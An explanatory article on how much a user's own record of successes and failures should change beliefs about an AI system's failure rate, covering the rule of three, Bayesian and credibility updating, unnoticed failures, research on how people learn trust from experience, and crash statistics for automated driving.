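# How much should firsthand use of an AI system move beliefs about its reliability?

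## What a personal record can show about a failure rate

People often judge an AI system's reliability by the results they get, which can disagree with the figures that companies and researchers publish. Suppose an office administrator asks an AI system to copy the amount due from 200 supplier invoices into a spreadsheet, and finds that all 200 amounts are correct. Her personal record, meaning the successes and failures she has seen while using the system, is 200 successes and no failures. She wants to know how often the system gets an amount wrong, and how much weight to give her own record if a published figure disagrees with it.

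She wants to know a failure rate, which is the number of failures of a stated kind divided by the number of uses. Here a wrong amount counts as a failure, but a badly formatted cell does not. Published evidence on failure rates comes in several forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compares what they do. Aggregate statistics pool counts of failures and uses across many users, trials or miles.

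Most of this evidence is based on far more than 200 observations. But each figure applies to a particular set of uses, users and software versions, called its reference class, and the administrator's invoices may fall outside that class. For example, a benchmark of clean printed invoices has little bearing on how well a system reads photographs of handwritten ones.

### The rule of three

Suppose the system gets each invoice wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n correct results in a row is then (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 100, the chance of 200 correct results in a row is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so roughly one user in seven would have a record as clean as the administrator's. If p is 1 in 20, the chance drops to about 1 in 28,500, so her record practically rules out a system that bad.

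By convention, statisticians look for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

After n independent uses with no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. The administrator's 200 clean invoices give a bound of 3/200, or 1.5%, and another 100 would lower it to 1%. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact number of clean trials needed for 95% confidence: 29 for a failure rate below 1 in 10, 299 for below 1 in 100, and 2,995 for below 1 in 1,000. Someone who uses a system ten times each working day would need more than a year to reach 2,995.

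Hanley and Lippman-Hand introduced doctors to the rule in a 1983 article. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, repeated it for surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their keyhole operations. They applied it to published series of these operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. By the rule of three, the true rate of these outcomes could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 operations for the largest series and 12 in 100 for the smallest.

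Some AI researchers now report failure-free results in the same way. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes software in which a language model writes engineering models in a formal notation and revises them until they follow the notation's rules. All 604 test cases succeeded, and the paper reports a failure rate below about 0.5%, rather than zero, for cases of that kind.

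### Why one failure outweighs many successes

The rule of three gives a worst case. To compare two possibilities, statisticians use the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose the administrator knows that she has either a poor system, which fails once in 100 uses, or a good one, which fails once in 10,000. The probability of one correct invoice is 0.99 with the poor system and 0.9999 with the good one. The ratio is 1.01, which is almost no evidence. For a hundred correct invoices, the ratio is (0.9999/0.99)^100, or about 2.7. If she began by thinking the two systems equally likely, she should now think there is a 73% chance that she has the good one.

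A wrong amount has a probability of 0.01 with the poor system and 0.0001 with the good one, so it is 100 times as likely with the poor system. She would need about 460 correct invoices to cancel the evidence from one error. After 199 correct amounts and one wrong one, the odds still favour the poor system by about 14 to 1.

The space shuttle illustrates this arithmetic. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of Challenger, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000. Officials took the success of earlier flights as evidence of safety. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The 24 flights before it were only 1.3 times as likely to all succeed under management's figure as under the engineers',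 while the loss was 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' figure.

However, a failure can count in a system's favour if more failures were expected. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works out where the imbalance reverses. In a safety test of 520 prompts, a tester would expect about five harmful outputs if the model produces them 1% of the time, and two or three if it produces them 0.5% of the time. Seeing none favours the lower rate by a ratio of about 14. Seeing exactly one still favours it by about 7, because one is fewer than expected at either rate. When the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, seeing none favours the lower rate by only 1.3, and seeing one favours the higher rate by 1.5. Similarly, one error in 200 invoices should lower the administrator's opinion of the system if she expected one in 10,000, and raise it if she expected one in 50.

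Kaur also shows how a user could learn faster. A success is stronger evidence when a good system is much more likely than a poor one to succeed at the task, and on routine invoices both nearly always succeed. If a task defeats the poor system nine times in ten and the good one only once in ten, a single success is nine times as likely with the good system as with the poor one. If the two failure rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, a benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence. These numbers are illustrative, and a user rarely knows how a good and a poor system would perform on a given task. Still, the administrator may well learn more from the messiest invoice than from another month of tidy ones, at least about whether the system can handle messy invoices.

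A simple count of successes and failures leaves out near misses, which are also evidence. On several flights before Challenger's last, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets without destroying them. Officials accepted these flights as successes. Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the seals to erode, so each flight with erosion was a warning. Turbine blades in the main engines had also cracked. The aviation regulator's convention treated a crack as a failure, but under a looser definition that counted only completely fractured blades, no engine had yet failed. If the administrator sees the system mistake a due date for an amount and then correct itself, her record still shows no failures by her own definition, but she has a reason to trust the system less.

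### Combining a personal record with a published rate

Suppose a published test puts the failure rate on invoices at 0.2%. Beta-binomial updating is a standard way to combine that figure with one's own results. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) explains that earlier knowledge, written as a starting belief Beta(*a*, *b*), counts the same as having already seen *a* failures in *a* + *b* uses. Each new failure adds one to *a*, each new success adds one to *b*, and the estimated failure rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*).

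Say the administrator trusts the published 0.2% as much as she would trust 500 uses of her own. That is equivalent to one failure in 500 uses, so a is 1 and b is 499. Her 200 clean invoices raise b to 699. The estimate becomes 1/700, or 0.14%. If one of the 200 had been wrong, the estimate would be 2/700, or 0.29%. Other degrees of trust give other answers:

| Weight of the published 0.2% | Estimate after 200 uses, no failure | Estimate after 200 uses, one failure |
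|---|---|---|
| 50 uses | 0.04% | 0.44% |
| 500 uses | 0.14% | 0.29% |
| 10,000 uses | 0.196% | 0.206% |

If the published figure should count as much as 10,000 uses, the administrator can practically ignore her own record, whether or not it contains an error.

A failure still moves the estimate more than a success does under this method. Each new result moves the estimate by the gap between the result (1 for a failure, 0 for a success) and the current estimate, divided by the total number of uses, including the new one. If the current estimate is 0.14%, one more correct invoice lowers it by 0.0002 percentage points, while a wrong one raises it by 0.14 percentage points. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) uses this update as a benchmark for how people learn about an AI system, and finds that people's beliefs move about half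 as far.

Insurers face the same problem when they price one driver's policy, and they write the same calculation as a weighted average. The driver's record gets a weight of n/(n + K), which actuaries call its credibility, and the average for all drivers gets the rest. Here n is the number of years (or uses) in the record, and K is the number at which the record and the average get equal weight. The administrator's 200 uses have a credibility of 29% when K is 500 and 2% when K is 10,000.

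Insurers can also use later claims to check how much weight to give a driver's record. Bailey and Simon (1959) did this with Canadian drivers in *An Actuarial Note on the Credibility of Experience*. In the largest class, drivers who had gone at least three years without an accident made 8% fewer claims than the class average, so the credibility of a clean record that long was only 8%. Drivers who had had an accident within the past year made 48% more claims than average, though this group also included newly licensed drivers.

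When a record is short and clean, the starting belief strongly affects the estimate. Winkler and colleagues give the example of a contrast agent, a substance used in medical imaging. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one caused none in its first 167. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the new agent's rate at 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known rate. Winkler and colleagues then add a starting belief centred on the old agent's rate, with the weight of only 28 patients. With that belief, the same record gives an estimate of 0.022% and an upper bound of 0.11%. Someone with no reason to expect the two agents to be similar would not be justified in using the 0.11% bound.

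They also warn against treating an upper bound as an estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for certain genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the false-alarm rate is at the rule-of-three bound, the chance that she had the disorder is about 2%. With their own best estimate of the false-alarm rate, the chance is 5.3%, so using the bound understates the danger. A programmer whose AI code checker has never raised a false alarm should likewise not assume that its false-alarm rate is at the upper bound when it reports its first serious bug.

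### Repeated tasks, unnoticed failures and new versions

All these calculations treat each use as an independent trial. But many of the administrator's invoices come from the same suppliers in the same layout, and a system that reads one correctly will probably read the next correctly too. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured this dependence by running AI agents on the same questions repeatedly, mostly 64 times each. They calculated the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between questions rather than chance differences between runs. It ranged from about 0.30 to 0.77. On one benchmark it was higher for GPT-5 than for the older GPT-4o at all three levels of difficulty. When a system is more consistent on each question, repeating a question reveals less about its overall reliability.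 Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, in conditions they call typical, spreading 400 runs evenly over 100 questions gives a standard error 68% smaller than spreading them over ten.

If N repeated trials have a correlation of ρ with one another, they provide as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent trials, which is never more than 1/ρ however large N is. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies this formula to language models that judged the same item ten times, and the ten judgements provided as much information as between one and two independent ones.

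Suppose the administrator's 200 invoices come from 20 suppliers, ten from each, and results from the same supplier have a correlation of 0.5. The invoices are then equivalent to about 36 independent trials, and the rule of three gives a bound of 8% instead of 1.5%. Invoices from one supplier are not exact repeats, so 0.5 may be too high. At 0.1, the 200 invoices are equivalent to about 105 trials and the bound is 2.9%. She needs this adjustment to predict how the system will handle new suppliers. For predictions about her current 20 suppliers, in the same proportions, all 200 results count in full.

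A record also includes only the failures the user noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical studies, tells reviewers of a study that found no harm to ask first how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If the administrator compared only 50 of the 200 amounts with the originals, her record covers only 50 uses, and her upper bound on the failure rate is 6%.

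Failures that users don't comment on seem to be common. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had an AI model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It flagged some kind of failure in 63% of them, and 79% of those were invisible, meaning the user gave no sign that anything had gone wrong. Some of these users surely noticed and left. Many had little chance to object, since 63% of all the conversations contained only one message from the user. Among longer conversations with a failure, 50% were invisible. Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old prompts. Failures were much rarer, and most were still invisible, but this test used only single messages, so it is weak evidence about what users of newer models notice.

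According to *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), 85.6% of failures were invisible among the least fluent users, compared with 22.1% among the most fluent, who push back more and refine their requests. The most fluent users also had more failures overall. A practised user may therefore complain a lot about the same system that a beginner is content with.

To allow for this, let d be the share of failures a user notices. A clean record limits only the failures she would have noticed, so the upper bound on the rate of all failures becomes 3/(n × d). If the figures for invisible failures are a rough guide to what users miss, 200 clean uses are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2% for the most fluent users and up to about 10% for the least fluent.

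The age of the record also matters, because a company can replace the model behind a product at any time, and results from the old version are weaker evidence about the new one. Actuaries have studied the same problem in drivers, whose habits and circumstances change. Mahler (1991), in *The Credibility of a Single Private Passenger Driver*, calculated how much weight an insurer should give each past year when predicting a driver's accidents. Among male drivers in California, the risk shifted so slowly that, with ten years of data, the latest year got a weight of 7.0% and the tenth year back got 6.4%. In an invented example where the risk shifted quickly, the latest year got 30.7% and the fifth year back only 4.7%.

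An AI system may change partway through a personal record. If the company changed the model after the administrator's 150th invoice, the current version has only 50 error-free results, and the upper bound on its failure rate is 6%. The earlier 150 are still some evidence if the new model resembles the old one. Published figures also become outdated when the model changes, so a careful benchmark of last year's model may deserve less weight than a few weeks of using this year's.

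### When the published figure comes from different uses

The main reason to give one's own record more weight is that a failure rate measured elsewhere may come from a different reference class. An event can belong to many classes at once, and its probability can change with the choice of class. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this difficulty affects all the main interpretations of probability, including those that treat it as a degree of belief. The administrator's next invoice is also a scanned document, a document in her language and a document from one of her suppliers, and the system may have a different failure rate for each of these classes.

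A published failure rate should be weighted by the number of observations behind it only if every user faces the same rate. Suppose the published 0.2% comes from ten million invoices and averages over two groups of users, who don't know which group they are in. For nine users in ten, the system handles their suppliers' layouts well and fails on 0.01% of invoices. For one in ten, it handles the layouts badly and fails on 1.91%. Ten million invoices give a very precise estimate of the average, but no user has a failure rate of 0.2%.

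In this case, 200 invoices should change the administrator's estimate substantially. If all are correct, she almost certainly belongs to the lucky group, and her estimate should fall from 0.2% to about 0.015%. If one is wrong, the chance that she belongs to the unlucky group rises from 10% to about 32%, and her estimate should rise to about 0.6%. If she had given the published figure the weight of ten million uses, her estimate would have stayed at 0.2% in both cases.

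So the proper weight of a published figure depends on how much users differ from one another. The Canadian insurance data fit this. Bailey and Simon found that a driver's own record had more credibility, relative to how often drivers in the class made claims, in the broadest class than in four narrower ones. The insurers had already sorted drivers in the narrower classes by age, marital status or use of the car, so those drivers differed less from one another and their individual records could show less. For the administrator, a benchmark of invoices in her own language and trade would deserve more trust than a larger one that mixes every kind of document.

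People are tempted to treat their own case as an exception to the general record. A range safety officer had estimated the reliability of solid rockets from nearly 2,900 earlier flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that mature rockets should form their own class, and guessed that their failure rate was 1 in 50, or a little under 1 in 100 with special care over parts and inspection. NASA officials went much further. They set the record aside because it came from unmanned rockets, and held that for a manned vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Manned and unmanned rockets did differ, but NASA had few flights to show that the difference mattered so much.

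The administrator's own record also has a reference class, which is amounts from invoices, as she submits them, with the versions of the system she has used. If she starts asking the same system to summarise supply contracts, her 200 results will all be on invoices, so a published test on contracts, even a mediocre one, may be the better guide.

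## Experiments on how people learn reliability from experience

Most people decide whether to trust a system based on the results they have seen and can remember, without calculating a likelihood ratio. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have run experiments to measure how far these judgments differ from the correct calculation, and in which direction.

### Small samples and memorable examples

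Tversky and Kahneman (1971), in *Belief in the law of small numbers*, asked psychologists at two professional meetings to imagine that an experiment on 20 people had given a statistically significant result, and to estimate the chance that a repeat with ten more people would also be significant. The median answer was 85%. A more reasonable answer is about 48%, and only 9 of the 84 respondents answered between 40% and 60%. Even trained researchers expected a small sample to resemble the whole population closely. Tversky and Kahneman called this belief the law of small numbers, after the law of large numbers, the theorem that the average of a large sample comes close to the true average.

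Someone who holds this belief will read too much into a short record. Twenty good answers from a chatbot may convince her that it is almost always right, although by the rule of three its failure rate could still be 15%.

The belief also leads people to look for causes where there is only chance. In another question, Tversky and Kahneman described a student who had found a striking effect in 40 animals and a weaker, non-significant one in 20 more. They asked what the student should do next, and the most common answer, from 30 of 77 respondents, was to try to explain the difference between the two groups. But differences of that size often arise by chance. An AI user can make the same mistake after a bad week. If a system fails once in 50 uses on average and she uses it 50 times a week, about one week in thirteen will bring three or more failures, even though the system hasn't changed.

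Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, found the same bias in experiments that rewarded accurate answers. Participants overestimated how often a short run of coin flips would be balanced between heads and tails. But with large samples, they underestimated how close the result would be to the true proportion. If this carries over to AI systems, people will trust 20 uses of their own too much and a published test with 20,000 uses too little.

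Memory also distorts people's sense of how often things happen. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) played groups of listeners lists of 39 names, each with 19 very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 listeners who judged whether their list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. Other listeners wrote down the names they could remember, on average 12.3 of the 19 very famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people judge how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they called availability.

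Availability is often a good guide, because common things are usually easier to remember. It misleads when something other than frequency makes an example memorable. Letters such as K and R appear more often in third place in English words than at the start, but most people in another test thought the reverse. Words that start with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place. Paying people for accuracy made no difference. By the same reasoning, an AI error that embarrassed the administrator in front of a supplier would seem more typical of the system than a hundred errors that each took her a second to correct.

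Tversky and Kahneman used availability to explain a related finding by the psychologists Chapman and Chapman. The Chapmans showed participants test material from invented psychiatric patients, including drawings of people, along with the patients' diagnoses. Participants greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients had drawn peculiar eyes, apparently because suspicion brings eyes to mind. They made such mistakes even when the true correlation was negative. A user who expects an AI system to get worse at busy times of day might likewise remember more of its errors happening at those times than actually did.

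### Rare failures in decisions from experience

All these participants gave estimates. Other researchers have studied what people choose when they learn the odds only from the outcomes they see, which psychologists call decisions from experience. In a 2004 experiment reported in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues offered students a choice between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, slightly more than the certain loss. Taking it resembles using an AI system without checking its work, which usually does no harm but occasionally does a lot. The certain loss resembles the time spent on checking.

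Half the students read the odds on a screen, and 36% of them gambled. The other half saw only two unmarked buttons. Each click on a button showed one outcome drawn from that option, and students could click as often as they liked, at no cost, before making a single choice for real money. In this group 72% gambled. Hertwig and colleagues used six such problems with 100 students, so that 25 students in each group faced each problem. Four of the results show the pattern:

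| Options | Rare outcome | Chose the first option after reading the odds | Chose the first option after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32, or a certain loss of 3 | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of winning 4, or a certain win of 3 | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32, or a certain win of 3 | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32, or a 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 32 | 64% | 12% |

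Students who sampled were more willing to risk a rare bad outcome and less willing to pursue a rare good one. In both cases they acted as if the rare outcome was less likely than it was.

One cause was that students stopped sampling early. The median student clicked 15 times in total, or about seven times per button, and a student who clicks a button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs 10% of the time. Across the six problems, 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the loss of 32, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected chose the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected.

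The other cause was recency, the tendency to give extra weight to recent outcomes. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's clicks into an earlier and a later half. The later half predicted 75% of final choices and the earlier half 59%. A rare outcome is unlikely to be among the last few someone has seen, so recency usually leads people to give rare outcomes too little weight.

Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that unlucky samples could explain the gap. They held that students who never saw the loss had reasoned well enough from what they had seen, and that a longer record would have corrected them. But people also neglect rare outcomes that they have met many times. In a 2003 experiment by Barron and Erev, participants chose between the same two losing options 400 times and saw the result after each choice. They gambled 60% of the time, often enough for a participant to lose the 32 points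 about 24 times. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, also argue that unlucky samples do not fully explain the gap.

Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, use another of Barron and Erev's problems to argue against the explanation that people simply like to gamble when the alternative is a certain loss. Participants could lose 9 points for certain or take a 90% chance of losing 10, and they chose the gamble only 37% of the time. The rare outcome here was the 10% chance of losing nothing, and participants again gave it too little weight.

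Hertwig and colleagues suggest that the same difference may exist between doctors and parents. A parent who looks up a childhood vaccine reads that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards. The doctor knows the same figure, but has probably vaccinated children for years without seeing a seizure. If the laboratory results hold for AI, daily users of a system, like the doctor, will tend to worry too little about its rare failures, while people who know of those failures only from published figures, like the parent, will tend to worry too much.

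### Overestimating a failure while acting as if it were unlikely

The availability heuristic suggests that people overestimate the likelihood of rare events, while studies of decisions from experience suggest that people neglect them. As an example of overestimation outside the laboratory, Barron and Yechiam cite a survey in which Americans put a smoker's chance of developing lung cancer at 38% on average, when the true figure was between 6% and 13%. To see whether the same person could make both mistakes, they asked 24 students to make estimates and choices in the same task.

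In each of 100 rounds, the students chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 15% chance of losing 20, which gives the same average loss. After every choice they saw the results of both options, so even those who avoided the gamble saw when the large loss came up. During the last 50 rounds they also estimated the chance that it would come up next. Their estimates averaged 27%, although it had come up in about 16% of rounds so far. At 27%, the gamble would lose 5.4 points on average, so anyone who believed that estimate should have avoided it. Yet the students gambled in 80% of those rounds. Fifteen of the 24 both overestimated the chance of the large loss and gambled as if it were unlikely. A second experiment, with 40 students and 400 rounds, gave similar results.

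Just after a loss, students gambled less, even though they thought another loss was less likely. Over all 100 rounds, they gambled 56% of the time just after a round with the loss and 77% of the time after a round without it. Yet they put the chance of a second loss in a row at 18% instead of 28%. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that chance corrects itself. Outside the laboratory, Barron and Yechiam similarly found that immediately after a suicide bombing, people thought the risk had fallen but behaved more cautiously.

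The conflict largely disappears once estimates and choices are separated. In studies of choices, people act as if a rare failure they have not met, or have not met lately, were less likely than it is. In studies that ask people to estimate how common a rare failure is, they overestimate it, especially if it is vivid. There is less evidence that people's behaviour overreacts to a recent failure. Students still gambled more than half the time even straight after a loss.

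For AI systems, this means that people's complaints can differ from their behaviour. An employee could say in a survey that a chatbot often makes things up, then send its next answer to a client without checking it. Belief and choice were still linked, however, since in most rounds the students who gave higher estimates of the loss were less likely to gamble.

### Losing trust in an algorithm after an error

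Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) described a stronger reaction, which they named algorithm aversion. People who have seen an algorithm make a mistake avoid it afterwards, even if it is more accurate than the alternative. Biswas and colleagues summarise the finding as people losing more trust after a few visible errors than Bayesian updating would justify.

A sharp loss of trust can be reasonable. The administrator comparing two systems earlier would have needed about 460 correct invoices to make up for one wrong amount. But people make a mistake if they then turn to a person, or to their own judgement, without asking how often that alternative is wrong.

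Later research shows that this aversion is not universal. In 2019, Logg and colleagues reported that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, a tendency they called algorithm appreciation. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) propose that people judge an AI system as they would judge a person, by how difficult its tasks are for people, which could explain both reactions.

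A person's failure on an easy problem is strong evidence of low ability, and success on a hard one is strong evidence of high ability. For example, a student who cannot add two-digit numbers will almost certainly fail at calculus, and one who can do calculus can almost certainly add. But if an AI system's errors do not follow what people find difficult, the same reasoning leads people to trust it too little after a silly mistake and too much after an impressive success.

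Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly and failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty. Then 911 people estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving particular problems, and 222 others estimated the chance for a randomly chosen person. For each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of adults who got a problem wrong, participants' estimates fell by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT.

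Next, participants learned whether ChatGPT had solved one problem and revised their estimate for another. The results imply that a failure on one of the easiest problems lowered trust about 6 percentage points more than a failure on one of the hardest, and that a success on one of the hardest raised trust about 12 points more than a success on one of the easiest. So in this test, successes on hard problems misled people more than failures on easy ones did.

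More experience helped only partly. Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people make 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or an AI system, telling them after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while humans were right 78% of the time on easy problems and 23% on hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55% of participants ended with this policy and 34% chose the AI for everything. When the same system was presented as a "black box", 73% chose the best policy and 15% chose the AI for everything. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

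In this experiment, people who judged the AI like a person mostly trusted it too much. They can also get stuck trusting it too little. Dreyfuss and Raux show with a mathematical model that someone who fully believes in a single scale of ability will end up using AI either for everything or for nothing. If she sees it beat humans on one type of task, she infers that it must beat them on the other. If she decides it is worse than humans and stops using it, she sees no further results that could change her mind.

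They also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData. They showed 905 current or expectant parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. All the answers were equally useless, but some were closer to the subject than others. For example, a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy gets no help from advice on where to install the seat or on brands of baby food, but the baby food answer is much stranger. Parents who saw the stranger errors lowered their estimate of Dewey's performance by 80% more than the other parents did. Of those who saw the stranger errors, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others, and 1.3% went on to use it, compared with 3.3%, a difference of about nine people.

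Dreyfuss and Raux regard the extra loss of trust as a mistake because most of Dewey's answers were very useful. That seems right for Dewey, but the parents could not know it, and the experiment did not test whether chatbots that make strange errors tend to be worse in general. If they do, some extra suspicion of an unfamiliar chatbot is sensible.

### Slow updating and carry-over between tasks

People often use one AI system for many tasks, and it may be much better at some than at others. Biswas and colleagues studied how 240 American adults learned about such a system. Each participant did ten trials of each of three tasks: finding grammatical errors, planning a one-day trip and answering questions about pictures. The order of the tasks varied. The "AI" followed a script that made it right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

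In every trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. Before each task, they also said how they would change their estimate if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Biswas and colleagues used these replies to work out how firmly each person held their starting belief, and from that how far each result should move it.

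Participants moved their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. Suppose someone starts out believing that an AI is right 50% of the time, as firmly as if she had already seen ten results, and it then gets nine of the next ten answers right. Her estimate should rise to 70%. If she moves only half as far as she should, it rises to 60%. Psychologists call this conservative updating, and they had been finding it in other settings since the 1960s.

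The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The calculation relies on people's answers to hypothetical questions, and random error in those answers would make people look slower to learn than they are. The strictest quality rules left only 3,430 usable updates and gave an estimated updating rate of 52% of the proper rate. More lenient rules gave 47% to 49%, but they do not remove the problem of random error.

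Conservative updating means learning too little from evidence and the law of small numbers means learning too much, but the two appeared in different tasks. Tversky and Kahneman noticed the apparent contradiction in 1971 and said that their respondents could hardly be called conservative. Those respondents were psychologists who judged a finished sample and predicted how the next one would turn out, while Biswas and colleagues' participants revised an existing belief after each result. The administrator might make both errors, forming a firm opinion from her first 20 invoices and then changing it too slowly as the rest come in.

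The results also limit how widely algorithm aversion can apply. If every visible error made people lose too much trust, their updates after errors should have been too large. The average update was well below the proper size, but the main analysis combines successes and failures, so it cannot rule out some overreaction to errors. This AI also made many errors, and a single error may shock people more when a system has seemed perfect.

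Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. If a participant's final estimate on one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate on the next was 3 to 4 points higher. The AI's accuracy on the earlier task had no further effect once the researchers controlled for the participant's own estimate. So someone who ended the picture task believing the AI was right 80% of the time would start the grammar task with an estimate 12 to 17 points higher than someone who had ended at 40%, although the AI was wrong on most of the grammar questions.

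Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks are unrelated, which may be too strict. A company that builds a good system for one task has often built good ones for others, so a user who knows nothing else has some reason to expect similar performance. The experiment was designed to make this expectation wrong. How much carry-over is reasonable for a real product depends on how closely its failure rates on different tasks are related, which most users do not know.

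Distrust can also spread from one system to another. Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment by Richardson and colleagues (2024) in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. Manoli and colleagues (2025) found that people who saw one AI system behave harmfully became more suspicious of all AI systems. Seeing one person behave badly had a weaker effect on participants' views of other people.

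Participants who thought the AI was more accurate let it answer more often, and those who were more confident in their own ability let it answer less. Before participants had seen any results, each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with an estimate of the AI's accuracy about 8 percentage points higher. Two colleagues who see the same ten answers from a new system may therefore still disagree about how accurate it is.

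### From the laboratory to daily use

The rare outcomes in Hertwig and colleagues' experiment had probabilities between 2.5% and 20%, while the failures that matter most in an AI system may be far rarer. If a system makes a serious error once in 1,000 uses, 82% of people who have used it 200 times will not have seen one. The tendency to neglect failures one has not seen should therefore affect more people in daily use than in the laboratory. How people react when they do encounter such a rare failure is less clear, because these experiments did not test it.

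The largest difference between these experiments and real use is feedback. Biswas and colleagues showed the correct answer after every trial, and they note that some real uses come close to this, such as when a programmer runs code and sees it crash. But many users have no such check. They count each failure they miss as a success, so their trust rises when it should fall. People can misjudge even their own work. Experienced programmers, for example, have believed that AI tools were making them faster when they were slower.

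Real users also choose which tasks to give the system and can stop using it for a task after one bad result, so their experience may come mostly from tasks they already trusted it with. Participants in the experiments had less freedom. Biswas and colleagues' participants saw the AI's answer even when they chose to answer for themselves, so losing trust did not stop them from learning about the AI, although it often would outside the laboratory.

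Daily users, however, have much more experience than most participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's first experiment. Fewer than a quarter of the people who judged ChatGPT in that experiment, in December 2023, said they had ever used such a system. People who have since used one for years may have learned that it can solve a hard problem and fail an easy one. In the later experiment with 60 decisions, more than half of participants found the best way to divide the work, which shows that people can learn an unfamiliar pattern of errors when the feedback is clear.

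Ten trials per task are too few to tell whether slow updating still matters after months of use. If the system stays the same, a user has time to correct her beliefs about it. If the company replaces the model, revising her old belief at half the proper rate could leave her too trusting of a worse version or too suspicious of a better one.

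## Driver assistance and robotaxis: clean personal records against crash statistics

Owners of cars with automated driving features often argue that the system must be safe because it has driven them for years without a crash. Crash statistics are an unusually good check on this argument, because police have recorded crashes for decades and at least one company publishes how far its driverless cars travel.

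The argument applies differently to Level 2 and Level 4 systems, two of the levels of automation defined by the engineering body SAE International. A Level 2 system, such as Ford's BlueCruise or Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must stay alert and ready to take over at all times. A Level 4 system, like the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving without human supervision under certain conditions, such as within one city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary of research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, warns that Level 2 systems carry risks of their own. Supervising a car is monotonous, so attention fades, and many drivers trust the technology too much.

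### Five years without a crash

Suppose a commuter has used a Level 2 system for every mile of the past five years and has never had a crash. To judge his record, he needs to know how far he has driven and how often human drivers crash. Waymo equates 270 million miles with over 300 human lifetimes of driving, or roughly 900,000 miles per lifetime. Spread over 65 years of driving, that is about 14,000 miles a year, or 70,000 miles in five years.

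By the rule of three, the commuter's record gives an upper bound of about one crash in 23,000 miles, or 43 per million miles. Waymo cites police records from 2022, when human drivers in the US covered 3.2 trillion miles and 10.5 million vehicles were in 5.9 million crashes. That is 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. This rate uses vehicles rather than crashes because a collision between two cars goes on both drivers' records. So his five clean years cannot rule out a system that crashes 13 times as often as the average driver.

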